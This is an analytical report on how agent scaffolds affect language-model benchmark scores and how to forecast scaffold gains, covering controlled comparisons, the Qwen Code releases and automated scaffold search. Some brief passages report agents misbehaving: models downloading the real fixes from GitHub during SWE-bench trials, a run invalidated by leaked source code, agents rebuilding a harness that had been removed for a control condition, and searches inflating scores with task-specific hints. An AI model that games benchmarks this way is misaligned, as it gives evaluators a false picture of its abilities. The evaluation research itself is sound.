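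Some agents also lose marks on work they had already done correctly. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept editing a working solution until it had introduced a bug, then submitted the broken version. A scaffold could avoid this by testing each version and submitting the best one. The model needs no new ability for this, and the extra tests may take very little compute.

Finally, an agent may give up too soon or try too few ideas. NVIDIA let AVO work on one kind of kernel for seven days. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The resulting kernel ran up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, another highly optimized program. Long searches suit this work because software can measure the speed of every candidate.

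Search can also help where scoring is harder. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to pursue several lines of investigation in parallel, with tools and required rounds of review. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, against 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The research group Epoch AI ran the test, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress, so they could not have tuned the scaffold to the questions. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but missed two that others had solved.

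That looks like a real improvement in what people can get from the model, but how much comes from good design is less clear, because parallel branches and review rounds both use more inference than a single attempt. A fair test would let Gemini 3.1 Pro make repeated attempts at the same total cost. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tries to separate the effects of design and extra inference on ARC-AGI-3 by including a version that keeps working on the task in an unchanged harness. It still reports clear benefits from letting the harness change.

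Many of these fixes, such as retaining the model's reasoning, can improve a scaffold only once. A large jump may therefore mean that the baseline had an unusually bad fault, and engineers who have already removed such faults should expect smaller gains over the next three months than the jump suggests.

### Missing failures

The table lists the cases where both scores come from the same benchmark and the same set of tasks, so it leaves out the rise from 30% to 100%. For Astra, it uses the scores at maximum reasoning effort.

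| Model and test | Baseline | New scaffold | Main change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, kernel optimization (best run) | 190× | 427× | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | Claude Code replaced the benchmark's own agent | About half |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 98.6% | Retained reasoning and compaction | About a third less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction | About a sixth of the output tokens |
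| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | Parallel work, review and tools | Probably higher |

None of these cases gives a rate of progress. In the CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 cases, the better design already existed when someone measured the worse one, and for the kernel task, Anthropic has not said how long the work took.

The bigger problem is that people tend to write up a scaffold only when it works. An engineer who spends three weeks on a new memory system and gains nothing has little reason to announce it. If twenty teams tested scaffolds that had no effect, on a benchmark with a standard error of 5 points, the best of them would still appear to gain about 9 points on average, which would badly mislead a forecaster who read only that team's announcement.

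Luck of this kind cannot produce gains of 30 or 40 points, so the cases in the table show that large gains are possible. But they are poor evidence of how often such gains occur, because we don't know how many attempts failed. The headline CORE-Bench gain of 36 points was for Opus 4.5 alone. The average gain across the four Claude models Kapoor lists was about 15 points, including the loss for Opus 4.1.

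People also repeat favorable numbers without saying how they were obtained. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web had itself published the same comparison. A reader could easily attribute the whole difference to the new model, just as a reader of NVIDIA's subtitle could attribute a similar difference to the scaffold.

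Wu is unusual in reporting what went wrong. One perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. In another case, an automatic repair process hid that the planner was broken. When Wu removed the harness to create a control condition, the agents rebuilt it. This makes the harness's contribution hard to measure and suggests that strong models with the right tools may build some of their own scaffolding.

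A developer can account for the missing failures more easily than an outsider, because it can list every scaffold change its engineers tried in a given quarter, including the ones they abandoned, and average the results. Outsiders have to look for comparisons that report every combination of model and scaffold tested, such as those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

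## Checking the cases against controlled comparisons

In a controlled comparison, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and publish every result, including the losses. They can then compare the scaffolds task by task, so an unusually hard set of tasks cannot favor one over another. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2026. In some, the choice of scaffold changed a model's score by more than 20 points, and in others it changed little except the cost.

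### Large effects on HAL and GAIA

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers the widest range of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed its results for 18 models on eight benchmarks, which include software repair, web browsing and scientific programming. HAL typically ran each model both in its general-purpose agent, which acts by writing Python code, and in a scaffold built for the benchmark. Most of the benchmark-specific scaffolds improved accuracy, although some did so only by using far more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, switching to a research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A randomly chosen pair of models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

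Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score, in logits, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about half the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

It doesn't follow that choosing a scaffold generally matters more than choosing a model. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds in the data also appear on only one benchmark, so the scaffold terms can fit each benchmark separately, while each model has a single term that has to fit all of them.

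HAL's results are also noisy, because it ran most combinations only once. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* reports two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold that scored 54% and 68% and cost about $910 and $1,790. Those costs leave out the discount for text the model has already processed, so a user's actual savings may differ from the 100-fold savings that Gundlach and colleagues found in the strongest cases.

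Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment and published its hypotheses in advance. It compared three scaffolds on five models. ReAct, the simple loop, was the baseline. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plays three roles: it writes a plan, carries it out, and then either accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt then tells it to follow that plan. Each model made three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). These are the Level 2 scores, leaving out attempts that hit a technical error in Anthropic's web-fetching tool:

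| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gain is Opus 4.7's 28 points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 36. This figure depends partly on how Starace treats the technical error. The error ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with planner-actor-rater, 53 with planner-then-executor and none with ReAct. If those attempts count as failures, the gain is 14 points. The errors came from fetching web pages, so the lost attempts may differ from the rest, and the right figure could be anywhere between 14 and 28 points.

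The ReAct baseline also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore considers the comparison between planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor the clean test of structure. The difference between them was only 1 point for Opus (interval −4 to +7) but 26 points for Haiku (17 to 36). Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. Better tools may thus explain much of Opus's headline gain, but Haiku's result shows that control flow alone can have a large effect on a weaker model.

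Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A separate planning step probably helps a model more when it cannot reason before it acts, so people who leave reasoning on may see smaller gains.

### Small effects between coding agents

In February 2026, a METR researcher tested whether METR's own plain scaffolds understate what models can do. The researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared their time horizons with those METR had measured in its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. To account for chance, METR used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two performed about equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did better, but the difference is not statistically significant.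 Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

Those percentages show the direction of a difference but not its size. A result of 50.7% could mean that the two scaffolds perform almost equally well or that the measurements are too noisy to separate them. The researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, though probably not by more than a factor of two in horizon. New models take about four months to produce a gain of that size, so METR's test is good evidence against a huge gain but doesn't rule out one large enough to matter in a three-month forecast.

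*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), from Shandong University, compares each model across scaffolds and also reruns it in the same scaffold with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. Liu and Han used seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code; OpenCode, an open-source product with similar tools; and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for shell commands and never shortens its history. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which would each take a person at least an hour, and four models also attempted 447 others. Liu and Han cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their early trials.

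On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13% of outcomes, while changing the model changed 26%. The model edited mostly the same files regardless of the scaffold.

That 13% could easily obscure a small but useful gain. A scaffold that reliably solved two more of the 45 tasks would raise the score by 4 points but add only about two changed outcomes to the six that change at random. Even if all six changes favored one scaffold, the result would be barely significant, since chance alone would produce it 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3%, of the time.

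The larger set of tasks gives more precise estimates. In eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the 90% interval excluded any difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that, on average, models don't repair much more software with a far more elaborate scaffold.

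Some models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, likely because of a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted Qwen to continue when it hit the limit, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 trials that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, and a rerun gave nearly the same lead. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model.

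A small difference in percentage points can also be a larger improvement when scores are near 100%. On the tasks in the larger set that all three scaffolds completed, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. If that difference is real, switching from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code removes 29% of the failures, a gain of 0.36 logits, about the same as going from 50% to 59%. The difference was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons.

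Several other studies of coding agents also find small differences for most models:

- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points within a model.
- Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.
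- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has the largest set of tasks, with 642. Differences stayed under 2 points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but reached 7.5 points for a model called Inkling.
- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same codebase, so that early mistakes could cause trouble later. No scaffold completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent did.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Difference in accuracy |
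|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 hard, 445 others scored | Mostly within 5 points on the larger set; up to 14 on the hard tasks |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 0 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi, Opus 4.8 | 1 × 2 | 80 | 1.25 points for the neutral scaffold (95% interval: 10.0 for it to 7.5 against) |
| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | 1 × 2 | 80 | 1.25 points for OpenAI's scaffold (95% interval: 6.9 for it to 4.4 against) |
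| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 × 3 | 642 | 0.2 to 7.5 points |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | 4 × 4 | Chains of requests | 0 to 29 points below mini-SWE-agent |

The 29-point loss in the last row is for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. That model did significantly worse in all three scaffolds with more tools, and it also broke working code more often.

### Costs vary more than scores

The same studies find much larger differences in the tokens or money used. Vats and Golev measured up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found gaps of 5 to 30 times between two scaffolds. Liu and Han found that the difference in cost ranged from under 10% for some models to three or four times for GLM-5.3-Flash, where the extra spending brought no detectable gain in accuracy.

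Liu and Han traced these differences to the text that a scaffold sends with every model call. Claude Code starts with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode with 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent with 800. Each scaffold then adds its record of the work so far. The scaffold with the shortest starting prompt doesn't always use the fewest tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code because it took 141 steps instead of 104, which made the record longer.

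Some of the published cost gaps may come from how researchers connected the model. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study of seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, another minimal scaffold. The study found that accuracy differed by a few points and cost differed much more. However, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Claude Code received almost no discount for repeated text in that study, while the other scaffolds received it on 56 to 85% of their input, and that correcting for this reversed several cost rankings. Arjmandi withdrew earlier cost figures after finding that the study's software had counted repeated text twice for the neutral scaffold.

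A scaffold that costs less to run can still improve what a model gets done, because a team with a fixed budget could spend a threefold saving on more attempts. Most of these comparisons omit this gain because they report accuracy and cost separately instead of giving every scaffold the same budget.

### Why the studies disagree

The conflicting results include two for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. On CORE-Bench, the model scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on METR's tasks it did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. The model and Claude Code were the same in both tests, so the explanation has to involve the baseline scaffold, the tasks or both.

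A weak baseline is probably the most important cause. HAL's general-purpose agent, CORE-Agent and Starace's version of ReAct all left some models well short of what they could do, while METR compared Claude Code with a loop that already worked well. In one study cited by Liu and Han, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An engineer who started from the minimal connection could report a gain of 54 points just for finishing the setup.

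A scaffold is weak when it lacks something the task requires, so a simple scaffold isn't necessarily weak. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, but it roughly matches Claude Code because a shell lets a capable model read files, edit them and run tests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes an experiment in which Lewis gave a model a very small context window and changed only how the scaffold managed it, which raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a larger window, the same change might have had no effect. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window on 11 of 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but it also failed most of those tasks in the other scaffolds, which shorten the history.

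Task type also matters, though the evidence is less clear. Nearly all the findings of small effects come from repairing or extending software, which developers train their models to do and which needs few tools. GAIA and some of the HAL benchmarks require browsing, where the choice of tool may matter more. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 did 9 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold on tasks from real codebases but 24 points better on programming-contest problems, and these differences nearly cancel in the overall average. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and it included only 19 contest problems, so the result needs replication. Liu and Han tested one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis and again found only small differences between scaffolds. A forecast for software repair may therefore carry over to other work that a model can do by writing code, but applying it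 to web research is less safe.

Some of the large gains may come from tuning a scaffold to a benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for HAL's specialist scaffolds, while noting that many are quite general in design. HAL ran most of these scaffolds only on the benchmark they were built for, so its results can't show whether tuning explains the gains. Tuning could also make differences look too small. John Yang helped create both SWE-bench and mini-SWE-agent, so this simple scaffold may suit that benchmark unusually well, and a commercial product could have advantages on other tasks that SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure.

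Training a model inside its developer's scaffold could also produce large gains, since Anthropic can train Claude in Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. At least some models show this effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. But the effect seems weak in the frontier models tested on ordinary coding tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold either, and Arjmandi found no clear average advantage for Anthropic's or OpenAI's scaffolds.

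Noise can explain many of the reported differences below about 8 points. Liu and Han cite ten reruns of unchanged setups on SWE-bench Verified whose scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In their own tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have passed a significance test if taken alone. Noise also inflates the gap between the best and worst scaffolds' scores, because that gap can never be negative. Starace's 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions is one example, with an interval from −2 to +13.

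But noise cannot explain Haiku's 26 points or Opus 4.5's 36 points on CORE-Bench. The comparisons suggest that replacing one good coding scaffold with another usually changes accuracy by less than 5 points, while fixing a specific mismatch between a scaffold and a model or task can add 10 to 35 points. A forecaster should look for evidence of such a mismatch in today's scaffold before predicting a large gain. Without that evidence, a change of less than 5 points is the better starting estimate. That estimate is based on existing scaffolds, though, which may all lack some feature that engineers will add in the next three months.

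### Do stronger models gain less?

A more capable model might need less help from its scaffold, because it can keep track of its own plan, write a missing tool for itself and notice its own mistakes. If so, forecasts for frontier models should be lower than the average result in these studies, most of which include weaker models.

Guo and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench Verified for several generations of Claude models. The table leaves out the scores from Anthropic's own scaffolds:

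| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |

The table is weak evidence for a steady decline. The spread shrinks with each generation in both points and logits, so the decline is not simply a result of scores getting closer to 100%. But Guo and colleagues also list 80.9% for Opus in Anthropic's own scaffold, and including it raises the last spread to 0.44 logits, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They warn that the comparison is not perfectly controlled, and the Opus row combines two different models. The first row may also mix the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in 2024, in which case some of its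 20 points came from a better model.

Ramp, a business-software company, ran coding models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell, which gives a more direct test. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plotted the change in score for 13 of these models against a general index of model ability. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks highest on the index among the models micjm lists individually, lost 0.4 points, and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

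Stronger models tended to lose less, but the relationship had a p-value of 0.051 and explained only 30% of the variation. For example, Terra and Muse Wonder had similar index scores, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The developer may matter as much as ability, since OpenAI models had the two largest losses and Anthropic models had the strongest results. Twelve of the 13 models also appear to have done better in their developers' scaffolds, which strongly suggests that the scaffold matters, even if most of the losses were modest.

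*Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a study of four open-weight models in which planning improved accuracy for the weaker models but mainly reduced cost for the stronger ones. If other scaffold features follow the same pattern, better scaffolds will make strong models cheaper to use without making them much more capable.

Starace found the opposite on GAIA's harder questions, where Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Haiku or Sonnet did. On the easier questions, the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, so stronger models depended less on the scaffold there. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28. Starace suggests that scaffolds may matter more to a strong model on hard tasks, where a poor scaffold can leave its abilities unused. Starace's other possible explanation is that the easier questions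 left Opus too little room to improve, since it already scored 83% on them in ReAct.

Starace's baseline used different tools, which weakens this as evidence that structure helps strong models most. When the tools were the same, the choice between the two structured scaffolds mattered far more to Haiku than to Opus. But a three-month forecast covers better tools as well as better structure, so Opus's total gain is still relevant. Haiku also did worse with planner-then-executor than with ReAct, while Opus did much better. Haiku's plans may have been too poor to follow. A weaker model can therefore be very sensitive to its scaffold and still benefit little from a more advanced one.

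CORE-Bench also counts against a simple rule, because Opus 4.5 gained more from Claude Code than the older Claude models did. Present evidence makes it reasonable to lower a forecast of scaffold gains for a frontier model on ordinary coding tasks, where it already succeeds most of the time in a good scaffold. There is much less reason to lower the forecast for tasks the model usually fails, which matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a model could take over a whole job. None of these studies gave each model tasks that it solves about half the time in the baseline scaffold, which would be a better test because weak and strong models would have equal room to improve.

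## Measuring how gains accumulate over successive versions

Comparing two finished scaffolds doesn't give a rate of progress, so researchers have to follow one scaffold through many versions while keeping the model fixed. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues did this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) with Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba. Months of rapid development made Qwen Code more expensive to run but did not clearly help it solve more tasks.

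### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

One study tested 35 successive releases of a scaffold, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3. Every release used the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which the researchers ran on their own server so that nobody could update the model during the study. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all. All but five of the tasks would take a person less than an hour.

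The releases in the study span roughly five to seven months, about twice the three months in Anthropic's survey question. Qwen Code first appeared on August 1, 2025, and NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.0.11-nightly.6* shows that v0.0.11 was out by September 12. NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.10.0* dates v0.10.0 to about February 9, 2026, and v0.10.6 was out by February 24, according to NewReleases' *npm @qwen-code/qwen-code 0.10.6*.

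The share of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs, ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, had the highest rate. The correlation between release order and score was 0.21 (p = 0.23), so there was no statistically significant trend.

A small upward trend could still have gone undetected. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points, as their range suggests, the best estimate is a rise of about 3 points from the first release to the last, but the data are consistent with anything from a 2-point loss to a 7-point gain. For a three-month forecast, the best estimate and both ends of that range would be roughly half as large.

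The differences between individual releases are harder to interpret. The two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues take as evidence that the scaffold caused the fluctuations. But the disagreement on the other 12.3% gives each release's average a standard error of about 2.5 points. If all 35 releases were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but a single jump is weak evidence of improvement. The largest improvement they report from one release to the next, from 27% to 34%, is about what chance would produce somewhere in a series this long. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the 27% score as 32.5%.

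The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, an increase of over 70%. The initial prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent made 18% more calls to the model, each of which sent the whole history again. In one case, token use rose by 52% in a day after the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool output reached the model, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%.

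Qwen Code had 3,990 commits (saved sets of code changes) from 327 contributors in 201 days, but much of this work had aims other than improving the agent's performance, such as translating the interface and supporting new input formats. None of the project's more than 300 automated tests ran the agent on representative coding tasks, so developers could make the agent worse or more expensive without noticing. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests agents as their scaffolds gain tools and skills, reports a related problem called "harness-induced forgetting."

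The Qwen Code result seems best treated as an estimate of what ordinary product development adds, since a team working only on benchmark performance would presumably do better. The study may also understate the value of the later releases. It stopped each attempt after ten minutes, which penalizes scaffolds that work longer, and its model may have been too weak to use some of the new features. Ben Sghaier and colleagues caution that other models and scaffolds could behave differently.

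### How automated scaffold search works

An automated scaffold search automates the engineer's debugging round. It runs the agent on a set of search tasks, groups the failures, has a model propose changes to the prompts, tools or code, and tests each change. It keeps the changes that raise the score and starts again from the new version.

In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues group failures only if the failures match on three points: what the grader rejected, what the agent did that led to it, and whether that behavior caused the failure. The model then writes several edits in parallel, and it can see which edits earlier rounds tried and which successful behavior to preserve. If several edits pass, the program merges them into the next version. Two edits that each help alone may interfere once merged, and the next round's run would reveal this.

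Other systems differ mainly in which model writes the changes and what information it gets. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an early system (2025), explored open-ended changes to agents without a fixed objective. In Meta-Harness (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier candidates before it writes the next one. The coding agent may run on a stronger model than the scaffold does, whereas in Self-Harness a model improves its own scaffold.

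### How much the searches gain

Zhang and colleagues started Self-Harness from a minimal scaffold and improved the score for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line:

| Model | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
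| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 gained more on the held-out tasks than on the tasks whose failures had prompted the scaffold edits. Since results on the held-out tasks were also used to select the edits, some of that gain may be luck. The percentages are consistent with only 42 held-out runs per model, in which case MiniMax's 21-point gain is nine more successes. The scaffolds probably improved, but how much is uncertain.

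In a larger experiment at Scale AI, *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents improve simple target agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Each run allowed up to eight evaluations of the target agent, and the version that scored best on validation tasks usually became the final version. The experiment tested seven configurations of the coding agent on five benchmarks, three times each, for 105 runs. The paper also includes 15 runs of GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer.

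| Benchmark | Starting score | Average of seven configurations | Best configuration overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 7% | 15% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail (tool use) | 38% | 46% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61% | 68% | 73% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 87% | 88% | 86% |

In a March 2026 blog post, Ursekar and colleagues reported an average gain of 8–9% for the best configurations on the first three benchmarks, which all involve tools. But in the paper's own results, the average gain was about 8 points over all seven configurations and 16 points for the best one. The GAIA gain is less certain than the other two because the experiment had no separate GAIA test set. There was almost no gain on GPQA and MATH.

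The searches leveled off early. On the tool-use benchmarks, the best version usually appeared before the halfway point, or within about four evaluations. A gain of 16 points over eight evaluations therefore probably came mostly from the first few, rather than at a steady 2 points each. On GPQA and MATH, Ursekar and colleagues varied the budget from 2 to 32 evaluations, and the scores stayed flat.

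The coding agents may have run out of ideas while further improvements were still possible. After the first phase of a search, more than half of their changes were to prompts, even when the task seemed to need new tools. Restricting the best agent to changing prompts, tool descriptions and parameters cut its average score over the five benchmarks from 61% to 54%. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so a search with a current model might well keep improving for longer.

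Gains were also smaller when the starting scaffold was better. Ursekar and colleagues compared a minimal agent with one that had more tools, better file reading and a much longer prompt. Across three benchmarks, the largest gains were 10.5 to 13.3 points for the minimal agent and 4.5 to 6.9 points for the more developed one. This is another reason not to assume that Claude Code or Codex would gain as much as a simple loop.

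They also tried to improve an existing open-source scaffold that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 89 terminal tasks. The most successful of three searches raised the number solved from 27 to 33. Another reduced the number of tasks that crashed or timed out from 41 to 27 but didn't increase the number solved, because the agent failed in other ways once it kept running. They ran each search only once and scored the result on the same tasks used for the search, so the gain of six tasks may be an overestimate.

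### Whether the gains carry over to other models

Developers often want to keep their scaffold when they change models. Ursekar and colleagues took scaffolds tuned for GPT-4.1 mini and ran them with other models. One TAU-Bench Retail scaffold added 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Sonnet 4.5. On GAIA, a tuned scaffold added 7 points for GPT-4.1 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 6. On SimpleQA, the gains were between 0 and 2 points.

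New tools and workflow changes tended to carry over better than prompts did. This is probably because a search tool gives any model access to the same information, while an instruction may correct a habit that the next model doesn't have.

A scaffold change can also raise scores on one kind of task and lower them on another, so an evaluator who tests only the first kind would mistake it for an overall improvement. In one search, the coding agent added a multi-step verification tool. The target agent's score rose by almost 6 points on GAIA but fell by 18 on SimpleQA, where the questions were simple and the extra steps got in the way.

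### Three months of work by a program

Automated search makes "three months of work" much less definite. An engineer might manage a few rounds a week by hand. A program that finished a round every two hours would complete over 1,000 in three months, and several such programs could run at once.

The gain would not grow in proportion to the number of evaluations. If most of it comes from the first few, a developer could find the easy improvements in a day or two and then see little change for the rest of the period. If the developer had already searched for improvements before launch, the forecast should be lower.

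After that, progress depends on other limits. One is the cost of testing. A single pass of Haiku 4.5 through the 89 terminal tasks cost about $180, so 1,000 passes would cost about $180,000. Another limit is the supply of tasks that software can score reliably. Progress also depends on the model proposing the changes, which can improve during the forecast period even though the model being tested stays fixed. A new model released in the second month might find a useful change that every earlier search had missed.

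A forecast that allows for automated search should state how many candidate scaffolds the search may test, how much it may spend and which model will propose the changes. The candidates also need to be tested on enough tasks, because a faster search tries more of them and is more likely to find one that scores well by luck. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and no candidate is a real improvement, the best of 10 will appear to gain about 8 points on average, the best of 100 about 13 and the best of 1,000 about 16.

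### Removing false gains

Extra attempts are a common source of false gains. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, and a new scaffold makes three independent attempts and picks a correct one whenever there is one. The scaffold then succeeds 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the time, although the agent reasons no better in any attempt.

A perfect selector is realistic only when software can check the answer, for example with a complete set of tests. If the scaffold picks one of the three answers at random, it still succeeds only 30% of the time. If it selects a correct answer in 70% of the cases where one exists, it succeeds 46% of the time.

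To remove this effect, an evaluator should give the baseline scaffold the same number of attempts, the same selector and the same feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports such a comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting scaffold had only a shell tool, and each method had a budget of five rounds or attempts:

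| Method | With the task's own tests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Starting scaffold, best of five attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Scaffold from automated search, one attempt | 69.7% | 67.4% |

With tests available, five rounds of search added about 2 points, or 0.4 points a round, while five attempts with the starting scaffold added 14 points. Five attempts with the scaffolds found by the search reached 79.0%, below the starting scaffold's 82.0%. Without the tests, the model had to choose among its own answers, and the gain from five attempts fell to about 4 points.

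A user who has tests and can pay for five attempts gets more work done that way, but the benefit comes from a larger inference budget, not from iterating on the scaffold.

A search can also raise its score by adding hints for particular tasks to the scaffold. For example, an agent might fail a task because a file called sales.csv separates its columns with semicolons. The search could fix this by adding an instruction to check the format of any data file before reading it, which would also help with other tasks. A note that sales.csv uses semicolons would fix this task just as well but help with almost nothing else. Both edits would produce the same score on the search tasks.

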